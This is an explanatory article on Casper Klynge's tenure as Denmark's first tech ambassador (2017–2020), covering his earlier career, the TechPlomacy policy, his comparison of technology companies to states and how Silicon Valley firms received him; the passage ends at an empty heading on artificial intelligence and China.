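# Casper Klynge as Denmark's first tech ambassador, 2017 to 2020

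## Who is Casper Klynge, and why did Denmark send an ambassador to the technology industry?

Casper Klynge is a Danish career diplomat who became the world's first tech ambassador in 2017, representing Denmark to the technology industry worldwide. He left the post in early 2020 for a job at Microsoft. The post was the centrepiece of TechPlomacy (short for "technological diplomacy"), Denmark's 2017 policy of making technology, and relations with technology companies, a foreign policy priority. According to *What is TechPlomacy?*, a page by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, no other country had done this before.

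### Kosovo, Helmand, Nicosia, Jakarta

Klynge has a master's degree in political science from the University of Copenhagen. Early in his career he worked in Brussels for the General Secretariat of the EU's Council of Ministers, where the member governments meet, according to CYBERSEC Forum's biography, *Casper Klynge*.

The EU's Political and Security Committee appointed Klynge to his first senior post, head of the EU Planning Team in Kosovo, on 2 May 2006 in *Political and Security Committee Decision EUPT/1/2006* (2006). Agence Europe (2006) reported that the team would consist of around 24 experts in policing and justice, plus administrative staff, to prepare for a possible EU "rule of law" mission. The committee first appointed him until the end of 2006 and then extended his mandate twice, the second time in *Political and Security Committee Decision EUPT/1/2007* (2007). The biography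 on Nordic Edge's website dates the Kosovo job from 2006 to 2008, but *Political and Security Committee Decision EUPT/2/2007* (2007) gave the post to Roy Reeve from 1 January 2008, so Klynge must have handed over by then.

Klynge then went to Afghanistan as senior civilian representative and deputy head of NATO's Provincial Reconstruction Team in Helmand, a southern province at the centre of the war with the Taliban. In such teams, civilian officials and soldiers worked together on security and local government. The Helmand team's overarching goal for 2010, according to the UK government's *Helmand Annual Review 2010* (2011), was for the population to increasingly reject the insurgency and support the Afghan government. Neither biography dates Klynge's time there, but Nordic Edge's list places it between Kosovo and Cyprus. A July 2018 profile, Mountain View Voice's *Denmark's ambassador to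 Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice*, also includes a posting to Darfur, in western Sudan, that the biographies don't mention.

The most detailed dates for the following years come from a careers database, The Org's *Casper Klynge*, and deserve some caution. According to the database, he returned to the ministry in Copenhagen in September 2011 as a deputy director for stabilisation, fragile states and Afghanistan, and became deputy director of the Africa department in August 2012. He became ambassador to Cyprus in August 2013 and stayed less than a year. The Danish prime minister visited during his posting, and in February 2014 Cyprus Profile (2014) quoted him on her talks with the Cypriot president, which covered the island's division, its economy and Syria's chemical weapons.

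In July 2014 Klynge moved to Jakarta as ambassador to Indonesia. He was also responsible for Timor-Leste, Papua New Guinea and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. In ScandAsia's *Casper Klynge; From Jakarta to Silicon Valley*, in June 2017, he described the work as a mix of foreign policy, development aid, water, waste and energy projects, help for Danish companies and a culture programme. He called it one of the best jobs in the ministry and was sorry to leave some of it unfinished, including a rainforest project in Sumatra.

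None of these were technology jobs. In a press release that NordenBladet reprinted, the ministry noted that Klynge had taken an active part in "the tech and digitization agenda" and had written about it. But it put his broad experience first, citing security policy, development, export promotion, and work with many ministries and the private sector. He took an executive course for technology leaders at Stanford only after he had started as tech ambassador, in 2018 according to The Org.

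Klynge thought the ordinary skills of a diplomat were useful in the post. In *Denmark's First-Ever Ambassador to Silicon Valley Tackles Promise and Pitfalls* (The Washington Diplomat, May 2018), he said that parts of the job were "very similar" to what he had done for Denmark, the EU and NATO, but with a different partner. Two months later he told the Mountain View Voice that the post was "diplomacy at its core". He also compared it with his work in Helmand "at a very critical time", and said that the tech post felt like the most important thing he had ever been involved in.

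In a 2017 GovInsider interview, *Meet the world's first Tech Ambassador*, Klynge drew on examples from Indonesia. He suggested that blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, could help fight corruption there, and that drones could help find out what people need after a disaster. He told ScandAsia that an ambassador in Jakarta has fairly clear lines to follow, but that the new post was "virgin territory" and he did not yet have a clear answer about how it would work.

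### From announcement to first day

The Danish foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, announced the post on 26 January 2017 (McGinty, 2017, *Denmark's digital ambassador*) at a conference in Copenhagen on the foreign service of the future. About 200 guests attended from business, research, the press and other countries' foreign services. The ministry's text, republished by the Diplomatic Portal, still used the title "digitisation ambassador". Samuelsen argued that technology was changing Danish society so much that it had become "a matter of foreign policy". He added that companies such as Google, IBM, Apple and Microsoft now had more economic strength, and more effect on everyday life, than many of the countries where Denmark kept an embassy.

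He announced the job well before he had settled the details. Two weeks later he would not say when he would fill it, whom he would appoint, or what resources the ambassador would have, according to KPBS's *Denmark's Foreign Service Will Soon Send An Ambassador To The Tech World* (2017), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. On 24 February, The Next Web's *Denmark is appointing an ambassador to big tech* (2017) reported that the government was still looking for a candidate and working out the details.

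Martin Marcussen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, expected the new ambassador to be something like Denmark's existing Arctic ambassador, with a title, an office and a lot of travel. "It's just one person, so one can't expect too much," he said in The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to appoint world's first digital ambassador*. He also told NPR that he was wary of the post because he saw it as the culmination of a trend since the financial crisis towards using diplomacy to serve commerce. Other critics questioned the timing. Facebook and Apple had recently invested more than $1 billion in Denmark, where each was building a huge data centre, and to these critics the announcement looked like an advertisement to other investors.

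Samuelsen denied both charges. He told the Washington Post that the role was "definitely not going to be symbolic", in an interview summarised in *Denmark to Appoint a 'Silicon Valley Ambassador'* (Vanian, 2017), and he assured NPR that it was no sales gimmick. But he had given critics some grounds for the commercial charge, because in the same Washington Post interview he cited the data centres as examples of the job-creating projects he wanted the ambassador to work on. A Facebook executive had put the number of jobs at the company's Odense site at 150. Samuelsen also raised privacy and the questions that the companies' large stores of data posed for individuals and states.

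His fullest explanation is an article he wrote for HuffPost a week before his first visit to the United States as foreign minister, a trip to Silicon Valley. By now the post was "Tech Ambassador" and the policy had its name, TechPlomacy. Samuelsen gave two reasons for making technology a foreign policy priority:

1. Denmark could not deal with technology "in a black box" at home. Its effects on society were political, economic and ethical, and in his view waiting to see what happened was not an option.
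2. Denmark had something to offer. The European Commission's 2016 index of digital economies and societies ranked the country first, and Samuelsen counted that as "soft power", meaning influence through example and attraction. He admitted to weak spots as well: too many companies that had not digitised, too few IT specialists and a deficit in online trade.

The article also describes how the policy would work. Danish embassies would act as "satellite outposts" and send home what they learned about technology, to inform policy on areas from drones and data protection to health care, energy and transport. Danish diplomats would talk to Google, Facebook, Apple and Alibaba, but also to start-ups, universities, civil society groups and cities. Samuelsen expected disagreements with the companies, as with any government, and thought these were as good a reason for dialogue as common interests. The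 stated purpose was to learn about global developments and to use Denmark's strengths to promote its interests and values.

Most of this is a case for paying attention to technology, which existing embassies could have done without a new ambassador. Samuelsen acknowledged that diplomats already did this kind of outreach every day, but he thought it lacked a system, and the ambassador was there to "spearhead" the effort across the whole foreign service. Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard (2020) later put the problem more sharply in *Diplomacy in the Digital Age*, describing a "diplomatic deficit" in which the world's diplomatic services were struggling to keep up with the speed of technology and the influence of the multinational companies behind it.

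The ministry named Klynge on 26 May 2017. The Local reported that he would live in Silicon Valley but have a global mandate, with frequent trips to other technology hubs and regular contact with people in Denmark. In June he was still finishing his work in Jakarta and flying back and forth to California. He was due to start on 1 September, according to a Reuters interview that month in Fortune's *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017). By then technological diplomacy was one of Denmark's five foreign policy priorities, alongside national security, Brexit, the Arctic, and a group made up of migration, instability and terrorism.

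### An embassy without a host country

An ordinary embassy handles one state's dealings with another. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Embassy of the Kingdom of Denmark in Beijing* lists four main tasks: maintaining relations between Denmark and China, helping Danish business there, making Denmark and its culture better known, and providing visas to Chinese citizens and assistance to Danes. Embassies everywhere also gather information and send it home to influence what the government knows and does, as Klynge told The Washington Diplomat.

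An ambassador to a country begins by presenting credentials, a formal letter of introduction from one head of state to another. In *Speech of H.E. Mr. Per Fabricius Andersen*, Andersen (2023), one of Klynge's successors in Cyprus, told the Cypriot president that he was handing over the letters by which Queen Margrethe II had appointed him and the letters recalling his predecessor. Google has no head of state to receive such a letter.

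Klynge's office did much of the work of an embassy, without the ceremony or consular services. If a Danish ministry had an issue with a particular company, his office would raise it, which he described to the Internet Health Report as "very similar to what you would do as an ambassador to a country". Unlike a foreign ministry, however, a company might not know what an ambassador is for. Klynge called the operation "an embassy startup" and said the two sides still lacked a common understanding of what an embassy does.

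In 2017 Klynge gave GovInsider four tasks for the post.

- **Partnerships.** The government wanted the companies' advice on subjects like cyber security, and a conversation about ethics as start-ups grew into giants. Klynge also saw room for joint work on running data centres with clean energy and on keeping terrorist groups from spreading their ideas online.
- **Influence.** He had a mandate "to disagree, to convince, and to express concern", and he expected to need it most over the protection and use of personal data.
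- **Early warning.** From Silicon Valley he hoped to see trends before they reached Denmark. His example was Uber, the ride-hailing company, which had entered a market unprepared for its way of operating.
- **Changing the ministry.** He planned to lead the digital overhaul of the Danish foreign ministry itself, with help from his contacts in the companies.

This list does not include promoting Denmark as a separate task, although Klynge told GovInsider that he hoped to promote the country's talent and persuade start-ups to set up there. Diplomatic Courier's *The Rise of the Tech Ambassador*, drawing on an article in Wired, gave commerce more weight. It described his tasks as those of any other diplomat, and its examples were investment from the West Coast companies and Danish exports. Klynge estimated in The Washington Diplomat in May 2018 that the commercial side took "perhaps only 5 or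 10 percent" of his time. There is no outside record to check that against, and he had an interest in giving a low number after what critics had said in 2017. Export and investment promotion was part of the official mandate, alongside security, cyber and development policy, but Denmark also had other people doing that promotion. According to Diplomatic Courier, the ministry already ran an innovation centre in Palo Alto, with sister offices in New Delhi, Seoul and Shanghai.

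Special envoys were not new either. The Christian Science Monitor's *Denmark's envoy to the global 'other'* pointed out that recent American presidents had appointed many of them. Klynge told GovInsider that the new part was a country having "a structured organised interaction directly with these companies". The ministry gave him resources for this as well as a title.

Klynge had a team rather than Marcussen's one-man office. In May 2017 the ministry promised staff in Silicon Valley and a secretariat in Copenhagen, but did not say how many people. By the time of the GovInsider interview later that year, the office also had a team in Asia, which other descriptions place in Beijing. The only head count is from May 2018, when The Washington Diplomat reported roughly a dozen people in Silicon Valley, four in Copenhagen and three in Beijing, or about 19 in all. A presence in Nairobi was on the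 way. Klynge's deputy, Mikael Ekman, was also a career diplomat and had earlier been deputy head of mission at the Jakarta embassy, according to Stanford Law School's *Prototyping for Policy*.

The Californian office was in a plain complex above an expressway in Palo Alto. The Mountain View Voice's reporter found a table-football game there, near two framed photographs of the Danish monarchs, and a long row of bicycles outside. The office's later description of itself lists only Copenhagen, Silicon Valley and Beijing, not Nairobi, which had also been planned. Beijing has since been dropped, and the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* now mentions two offices, Copenhagen and Silicon Valley.

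## What did Klynge mean when he compared technology companies to states?

Klynge meant that the largest technology companies have as much influence over Danish life, and over world affairs, as many of the countries where Denmark keeps an embassy. He did not mean that they are states in law. Put together from his interviews, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Big Tech, meaning the largest technology companies, affects the lives of Danes more than many countries do.
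2. The companies also act in foreign policy, which used to be the business of governments.
3. A state keeps diplomats wherever that kind of influence lies.
4. So Denmark needs diplomats who deal with the companies.

Klynge mostly appealed to experience to support the claim about daily life. In December 2019, he said at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, that many people in London, Copenhagen or Palo Alto, especially younger ones, would say if asked that Instagram or Snapchat had a bigger impact on their lives than "country X or country Y". That is plausible, but he was guessing how people would answer, and a lot depends on the country. The claim is easier to believe about Timor-Leste, which Klynge used to cover from Jakarta, than about Germany.

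Geoffrey Parker, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, gave a more concrete example in an interview for *As US high tech surges, Silicon Valley becomes a diplomatic outpost* (Johnson, 2017). He said that if a seller on Amazon defrauds you, you go to Amazon rather than the city council, and Amazon fixes it. Here a company does a small part of what a public authority would otherwise do.

Klynge's example of a company acting in foreign policy was Microsoft, which wanted governments to agree on a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty to protect civilians from cyber-attacks by states. He told the Chatham House audience that Microsoft was filling a role "very similar to what nation states did in the past". The comparison has some merit, because rules for conflict between states are a very traditional subject of diplomacy. But Microsoft could only propose the treaty, and governments would have had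 to sign it. Campaign groups also lobby for treaties, and governments do not appoint ambassadors to them.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that companies' influence is a reason to send them diplomats. Denmark sends diplomats to Indonesia partly because it cannot pass laws for Indonesia, but governments can and do regulate companies. France's data protection authority fined Facebook €150,000 in May 2017, according to the Reuters article in Fortune, and the EU fined Google $2.7 billion a month later. The argument therefore works only if law is not enough by itself.

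In May 2018 Klynge told The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, that governments would not be able to regulate because technology changed too fast, and that the industry could not regulate itself either. At Chatham House he added that the Danish government had recognised that it did not fully understand the technology, and that the gap in its understanding grew every year. On this view, part of a diplomat's job is to find out what lawmakers need to know. The fines also give his argument some support. The one against Google was more than twice as large as any earlier EU antitrust penalty, but Johnson pointed out that Google's parent company had $92 billion in cash.

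### From "new nations" to "not as nation states"

Klynge's minister, Anders Samuelsen, made the comparison first. When he announced the post in January 2017, he called the American technology giants "a type of new nations", in remarks quoted by Marzouki and Calderaro in *Global Internet Governance*. Klynge's wording was usually more careful, and it changed over the next three years.

Klynge's early comparisons were about how much influence technology companies have. In June 2017, before he started the job, he told Reuters that many of them had "a much greater degree of influence than most nations". A month later he told Johnson that they were becoming "almost superpowers on a global scale".

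In 2018 Klynge told The National that technology companies' economic power could turn into political influence, "a role similar to states". The interviewer asked whether Apple would be a bigger world power than Denmark in 20 years. Klynge did not answer directly, but he said that if governments failed to act, the companies would challenge "governance in its traditional sense", in Denmark and elsewhere. That year he also told the Internet Health Report that the companies' state-like influence was the reality "whether we like it or not".

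In October 2019 Klynge told VentureBeat that technology companies' impact on his life was "a lot bigger in many ways" than that of "country X". He named Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. This time he limited the comparison, saying that his work would supplement traditional diplomacy and that there would still be embassies between capitals.

Klynge explicitly limited the comparison at Chatham House in December. Robin Niblett, the institute's director, understood him to have said that the companies were "more like nation states". Klynge replied that governments should treat them as entities with an impact on global affairs, "not as nation states".

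Klynge had made the remark about Microsoft's state-like role only minutes earlier, so this was probably not a retreat from it. He seems to have thought that the companies do some of what states do but are still not states. That is close to calling them de facto states, bodies that exercise some of a state's power or influence without having its legal status.

*The TechPlomacy Approach*, a paper by the Office of the Danish Tech Ambassador, states that technology companies' economic and political power can "match - or even surpass" that of nation states. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs still uses the stronger version of the comparison, saying that their power "rivals nation states".

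### Is Apple as big as Denmark?

Klynge quantified the comparison only once in these interviews, when he told The National that Apple's annual turnover was "the same as Denmark's GDP".

Apple's annual net sales were smaller than Denmark's gross domestic product (GDP). Apple's *Q4 FY18 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2018) show net sales of $229.2 billion for the year to 30 September 2017, the last full financial year before Klynge spoke. Denmark's GDP in 2017 was $331.6 billion, according to the World Bank series in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for Denmark*. Apple's net sales were about 69% of Danish GDP that year and about 75% the next.

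A gap of that size is forgivable in an interview, but comparing turnover with GDP is a bigger problem because they measure different things. Turnover is all the money a company takes from sales in a year, including what it pays to suppliers. GDP counts only value added, which is the value of each producer's output minus what the producer bought from others to make it.

The economist Paul De Grauwe and his co-author explained the difference with a car, in De Grauwe and Camerman (2002), in *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?*. A steel company sells wire to a tyre maker. The tyre maker sells tyres to a car company, which sells cars to the public. If you add up the sales of all three, you count the wire three times, whereas GDP counts it once. A comparison of a company's sales with a country's GDP therefore makes the company look too big. In UNCTAD's *Are Transnationals Bigger Than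 Countries?* (2002), the UN's trade and development body called such comparisons "conceptually flawed" and gave a better method:

Value added = salaries and benefits + depreciation and amortisation + pre-tax income

Apple's value added in 2017 was probably between 22% and 30% of Denmark's GDP. The lower figure counts only Apple's pre-tax income of $64.1 billion and its depreciation and amortisation of $10.2 billion, about $74 billion in total. Value added also includes employees' pay, but Apple's accounts do not give total pay. The higher figure, about $101 billion, therefore treats all $26.8 billion that Apple spent on research, selling and administration as pay. This leaves out employees whose pay falls under the cost of sales, but includes a lot of spending that was not pay.

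A third measure is market value, which is what all of a company's shares are worth at one moment. Reuters used it in its 2017 article, placing Denmark's GDP between the market values of Facebook and Oracle. Market value depends on the profits investors expect over many years, so comparing it with GDP is a bit like comparing the price of a house with somebody's annual salary.

| Measure | Amount in 2017 | What it counts |
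|---|---|---|
| Denmark's GDP | $332 billion | Value added in the country in a year |
| Apple's turnover | $229 billion | All sales in a year, including the cost of bought-in parts |
| Apple's value added (estimate) | $74–101 billion | Apple's own contribution to output in a year |
| Facebook's market value (June) | $437 billion | The price of all its shares at one moment |

Apple could still have had great influence at a quarter of Denmark's size. De Grauwe and Camerman themselves warned that size and power are far from perfectly correlated, and that political power is especially hard to measure. But Klynge used the figure to infer political influence from money, and it can't support that inference.

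### Were the oil companies any different?

At Chatham House, Niblett raised the objection to Klynge that large multinationals have always had influence. He said the technology companies were now building up their offices in Washington and asking for rules, much as fossil fuel companies ask for clarity on a carbon tax. He suggested that the embassy in Silicon Valley might be only an "early outpost", and that in a few years the real work would take place in Washington, Brussels or Beijing.

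The Internet Association, the industry's lobby, played down the Danish move in 2017. Its general counsel, Abigail Slater, told Johnson that internet companies by their nature had to work with many groups, including governments. Höne notes in *Sharing the Same Playground?* that people have talked about "new diplomatic actors" since at least the 1990s.

Klynge answered that Google differed from ExxonMobil or Shell in its breadth. He said it was an advertising company, a search engine, a health care business and a maker of self-driving vehicles, and that each business fed the others. He had given VentureBeat the same answer two months earlier, adding that technology companies collected data on so many levels that their impact was "unprecedented".

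Klynge needed an answer of this kind because size does not distinguish technology companies from oil companies. UNCTAD estimated Exxon's value added in 2000 at $63 billion, about 38% of Denmark's GDP that year. Relative to Denmark's GDP, Exxon was bigger in 2000 than Apple was in 2017.

The breadth of the companies' business is a better reason, though it fits Google more closely than Apple or Facebook. A health ministry sees Google's health business and a transport ministry sees its vehicles, but somebody has to look at the whole company, and a foreign ministry is used to doing that with countries. The speed of the companies' growth may also matter. Parker called them "the new multinationals" but said they had spread across the globe far faster than their predecessors.

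At Chatham House, Klynge also compared software companies to arms manufacturers, which counts against the comparison to states. He said that weapons increasingly depend on software and artificial intelligence, so governments need to talk to the companies that make the software as they would to "any other producer of weapon systems". That is a sound reason to talk to them, but governments have long talked to arms manufacturers without appointing ambassadors to them.

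When discussing where the work should take place, Klynge conceded that "policy reigns supreme" and that governments' views still matter. He did not say whether Denmark would still need its outpost in three years. Denmark has kept its Silicon Valley outpost, so the ministry has evidently not decided that it can do all of this work in capitals.

### An envoy whom nobody has to receive

Unlike states, technology companies have no territory and sign no treaties. They can also ignore an ambassador's email, while a state is expected to deal with a foreign ambassador it has accepted.

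Klynge accepted this from the start. Before he moved to California, he told Johnson that he would not present credentials to the chief executive of Facebook or Google. He added that he didn't know what the companies would say "when we come knocking on their doors".

Klynge replied that the work did not depend on the ceremony. At Chatham House he said that, like most ambassadors, he gathered information and presented his government's views. He went further when an interviewer for The National asked what other governments should do: "You don't need a tech ambassador, but we do need a tech dialogue."

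This answers the legal objection but weakens the comparison with states. If a dialogue is enough, a senior official with good contacts could run it, and the comparison adds little except an ambassador's title, which might help secure meetings. Even that benefit was uncertain. In *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, researchers at the Danish Institute for International Studies later judged that the companies Denmark treated as "quasi-states" had not wanted diplomatic relations, and that the lack of access to their leaders had damaged the Danish plan. A company that ignores an ambassador risks some bad publicity, but not the harm to relations with another country that a government would risk.

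### Does an ambassador make the companies stronger?

Some critics worry less about whether the companies will listen than about what a state concedes by asking them to. The French study *Techplomacy* compares Denmark's tech ambassador with France's ambassador for cyber-diplomacy and the digital economy, who also had a mandate to talk directly to the big American platforms. It examines how new these practices are compared with older kinds of diplomacy, such as economic and science diplomacy, and whether they contribute to an "increasingly privately ordered digital world politics", in which companies rather than public authorities set more of the rules.

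Oxford Political Review's *The Ghost in the Machine of Modern Diplomacy* (2026) argues more bluntly that the Danish appointment, celebrated as innovation at the time, in retrospect "looks more like capitulation", because Denmark had implicitly accepted that private companies share authority with states.

This objection applies more to Samuelsen's talk of "new nations" than to Klynge's later wording, in which he denies that the companies have the standing of states. Denmark also seems to have had little to give them. Facebook already had two billion monthly users in July 2017, before Klynge arrived, and a visit from a Danish diplomat could add some prestige but not much power.

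Klynge also wanted companies to help make the rules, which is a more serious concession. He favoured a multi-stakeholder approach, in which companies and civil society join governments in the talks. A student from the London School of Economics asked the Chatham House panel whether states that did this risked losing their sovereignty to the companies' interests. Klynge said they would "probably" lose some of their power to govern, but "by not doing it I think we're going to lose it altogether."

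His answer is candid, which has some value coming from a serving ambassador, but he gave no argument for the second half. States can also consult the companies and then legislate without their agreement. Niblett had pointed out earlier in the discussion that the EU was trying to set global standards with its data protection regulation, although it had few such companies of its own. Klynge would have said that regulators need the companies' cooperation to understand how the technology works. That is a reason to make companies disclose more, but it does not show that they should help write the rules.

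Liane Saunders, director of strategy at the British Foreign Office, gave the student a more practical answer. She said the talks need the right balance of power, with smaller companies and less familiar voices included alongside the giants, and that it often takes a government to bring them together. On her account, the risk to sovereignty depends on who takes part in the talks and who convenes them.

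### The "diplomatic deficit"

In 2020, the year he left the post, Klynge published the argument in *Diplomacy in the Digital Age*, an article in the Hague Journal of Diplomacy written with his deputy, Mikael Ekman, and Nikolaj Juncher Waedegaard. It is a "practitioner's piece" that covers the reasoning behind the Danish initiative, their first-hand experience of it and "some hard-won lessons", and then looks ahead.

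In their abstract, Klynge and colleagues describe Denmark as a small, open and advanced economy with a lot at stake in the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a common name for the current wave of digital technologies. They write that the speed of new technology and the "massive influence" of multinational companies strain both traditional ways of governing and diplomatic services, and they give the resulting "diplomatic deficit" as the reason for the Danish initiative.

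The ministry's page *The TechPlomacy Approach* gives some of the reasoning. Its examples of technology changing society include automation and jobs, social media and elections, and digital business models and tax. It adds that states now compete over artificial intelligence and 5G mobile networks. The Office of the Danish Tech Ambassador therefore concludes that a government can no longer rely only on its traditional diplomatic relations to gather knowledge and defend its interests.

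The idea of a deficit is easier to defend than the comparison with states, because it requires only that something important to Denmark is happening where its diplomats are not looking. It doesn't depend on whether Apple is as big as Denmark, or whether Google resembles a country more than Exxon did. Researchers have taken up the phrase. *Studying Tech Diplomacy* (Bjola and Kornprobst, 2025) uses it, but also repeats the bolder claim, that the companies' expertise makes them more powerful than most states.

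The deficit has more than one possible remedy, since a foreign ministry could also retrain its existing diplomats or hire engineers. Klynge and his co-authors argue for new kinds of coalition among industry, governments and institutions. At Chatham House, Klynge had described a small version of this, an alliance on "responsible technology" that he hoped would push both companies and governments to act. When asked whether the world had the institutions it needed, he said probably not. He said he didn't know whether his alliance would succeed.

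## How did the companies receive him, and what did he achieve?

Some companies were open with Klynge from the start, while others kept him waiting for months. He had more success bringing governments together than changing what the companies did, and there is no documented case of a company changing a product or policy because he asked. Almost everything known about the meetings comes from Klynge, who had reason both to complain in public, since that put pressure on the companies, and to show that his post was working.

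### From "playing nice" to a joke about the Taliban

Klynge started in 2017 by looking for common ground. He told GovInsider that some of the big companies were already volunteering to discuss how to keep terrorist groups' ideas off the internet. A Wired headline that year, quoted in Diplomatic Courier, described him as "out to make nice with tech giants". For his first visit to Google's headquarters, he and his deputy wore suits without ties to look casual. He told VentureBeat that they met a Google employee in shorts, flip-flops and an old Metallica T-shirt.

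By July 2018 he was openly complaining about access, telling the Mountain View Voice that the companies were not used to "having an ambassador knocking on their door" and that some had been "very, very difficult to get access to". He had taken care not to sound like a regulator, but often met scepticism anyway.

Klynge gave his most specific example a year later, in *Dansk diplomati efter den teknologiske revolution*, an interview for the Danish journal Udenrigs (Rubin and Bojesen, 2019). He said he had needed nine months to get a meeting with an executive at one of the largest companies in Silicon Valley, to raise several specific issues that were priorities for the Danish government. He called the delay a real democratic problem, and said that the arrogance on some executive floors had at times shaken him. He did not name the company or say when this happened, but since he started the job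 in September 2017, he can't have got the meeting before June 2018.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in between. Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump. In March 2018 a whistleblower revealed that it had improperly gathered the personal information of 87 million Facebook users, including their religion, reading habits and political views, according to The Washington Diplomat. The scandal intensified the techlash, the public and political turn against large technology companies that had begun about a year earlier.

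Klynge told The Washington Diplomat that the techlash could be "a blessing in disguise" if it stopped executives from claiming that their platforms were neutral. It also helped his own office. In a September 2018 interview with the security software company Bitdefender, he said that people had often asked him why Denmark needed a tech ambassador, and that the scandal had shown them why. Some executives were slower to see the scandal's importance. Klynge told the Mountain View Voice that he could still hear them say, "That has nothing to do with us."

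In the same interview he said that his public rhetoric had changed over the previous eight months, "simply because in the beginning we were playing nice". He now wanted to encourage the companies to take more responsibility and, "gradually", to force them to. Monocle's *Cyber attaché* attributed the sharper tone to the scandals and the companies' aloof response to them. Klynge's own explanation was more about access, because the remark followed directly from his complaint that he had needed to try different approaches to get in. The timing also fits his explanation, since in May 2018, two months after the scandal broke, he was still telling The Washington Diplomat that Denmark favoured a "light touch" and worried about specific activities rather than about the big companies themselves.

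Klynge told Monocle that people in Silicon Valley had very often complained to him that Europe was out to get their technology companies. He told Rubin and Bojesen that he had also heard many complaints about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. He said the companies that made their money from data disliked it most, but that he had since found more understanding for it in the industry and among its investors.

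On the London panel in December 2019, transcribed in Chatham House's *Technology and Diplomacy in the Digital Age*, Klynge said that dealing with the Taliban in Helmand had been "a pretty good preparation" for some of the big technology companies. He stressed that he was joking, and he gave the companies some credit, saying that many now recognised that they had a responsibility. Two months earlier he had told VentureBeat that the word "regulation" caused "less nausea" in Silicon Valley than in 2017. He attributed this mainly to the scandals, and he expected further progress to come from pressure by governments, the media, civil society and the companies' own employees.

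### Microsoft and the others

Klynge saw "big, big differences between the companies" but, except for Microsoft, rarely said which companies he meant. He told the Mountain View Voice that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was accessible and willing to work publicly on the industry's problems. In late 2019 he took part in an event with Smith at the IT University of Copenhagen. A few weeks later, on a Chatham House panel with a Microsoft manager, Ashish Jaiman, he said he wanted to push companies to take more responsibility and added, "I'm not talking about Microsoft here".

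Klynge went to work for Microsoft a few months after that, so his later praise deserves some caution, but he had first praised Smith a year and a half before he left. Openness may also have been easier for Microsoft than for other companies, because Klynge spent much of his time on terrorist content, disinformation and illegal posts, which are mainly a problem for companies that run large social networks. Microsoft's network is LinkedIn, and Jaiman told the Chatham House audience that its professional users largely regulate themselves.

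Facebook, Apple and Google did receive Klynge at least once, in April 2019. He and his Australian counterpart had gathered more than 20 countries in San Francisco to discuss cyber security. They then took the ambassadors by bus to meetings at Silicon Valley companies, including those three, Microsoft and the security firm Symantec. Klynge told Rubin and Bojesen that the aim was partly to learn how the industry saw cyber threats, and partly for like-minded countries to give it the same message together.

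Visiting as a group was a sensible tactic for a country of Denmark's size. "We'll never win the fight with the big tech companies," he told VentureBeat, explaining why he wanted more countries and more responsible companies involved. But he did not say how senior the group's hosts were, and a group visit is not the same as the private meeting that had taken him nine months to get.

Less is known about how the Chinese companies received him. When Klynge spoke to VentureBeat in October 2019, he was about to fly to China to see Tencent, which owns the WeChat messaging service, and several blockchain and health care companies. He had been to China before and found its technology very impressive. His team there talked to the authorities as well as to companies. He did not complain about access in China or describe any results.

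Other accounts support what he said about access in Silicon Valley. The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* reports that when he left, he indicated to the newspaper Politiken that meaningful discussions had been difficult. *Tech diplomacy*, a later page by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, gives as its first lesson that access to headquarters makes a difference but that building the networks for it takes time. Both are consistent with the DIIS researchers' conclusion about access, but none of the three sources names the companies that were hard to reach.

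### What about the other 1%?

Klynge's main demand changed as the companies changed their message. In May 2018 he wanted governments and companies to work together because, he told The National, neither could regulate technology alone. The Washington Diplomat reported the same month that he had not ruled out voluntary self-regulation, which was not entirely consistent with that view.

By 2019 some executives were asking for regulation. VentureBeat's interviewer mentioned a speech on "smart regulation" by Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, and Klynge added Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg as another example. Klynge welcomed this but wasn't sure how much of it was "window dressing". He thought good regulation required transparency. He wanted lawmakers to understand enough about how the systems worked to write sensible rules, but he did not want the companies to open up their algorithms.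 He argued that the companies would benefit, because bad rules would hurt them.

This was also official policy. In *Denmark's response to the UN High-level panel on digital Cooperation* (2019), the government wrote that policymakers could not regulate the platforms well without enough insight into them, and called for more "information sharing from the industry". It also complained that parts of the industry had still not shown "a proper and genuine level of engagement".

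Klynge gave his best illustration at Chatham House. He said that when he raised terrorism, child abuse or illegal content with a senior executive, the usual reply was, "We remove 99% of all illegal content." He had learned not to congratulate them and to ask about the remaining 1% instead:

- How many posts is that in absolute numbers?
- Where do they come from?
- What is the company doing about them?
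- What should governments do?

At that point, he said, the conversation "finishes rather quickly".

The first question matters because a percentage means little without a total. If users put up 100,000 illegal posts in a month, 1% is 1,000 posts, but it is 500,000 if they put up 50 million. The figure also leaves out how long the other 99% of posts stayed online and how many people saw them before the company took them down.

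It is unclear how a company could know that it removes 99%. It would need to know how much it misses, and it can't count posts it hasn't found. It could estimate the total by having people check a random sample of everything on the platform, but then it would have an answer to Klynge's first question. Or the 99% could mean something narrower, for example that of the posts the company removed, its own software found 99% before any user reported them. In that case the figure would not measure how many illegal posts stayed up.

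The companies may have had decent reasons for holding back. Details of what gets past a filter could help people evade it, and the law on what can be posted varies by country. These are better reasons for not publishing the details than for refusing to discuss them privately with a government. Still, only Klynge's side of these conversations is public, and he did not name the companies.

The example also shows that Klynge could ask the four questions but had no power to insist on answers when an executive changed the subject. A legislature does have that power, and Denmark later turned to the law on a related problem. In January 2022, Danish authorities were moving ahead with plans to force social media companies to remove illegal posts within 24 hours, according to Arab News' *Beheading video outrage prompts Danish crackdown on illegal Facebook posts* (2022).

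### Artificial intelligence and China

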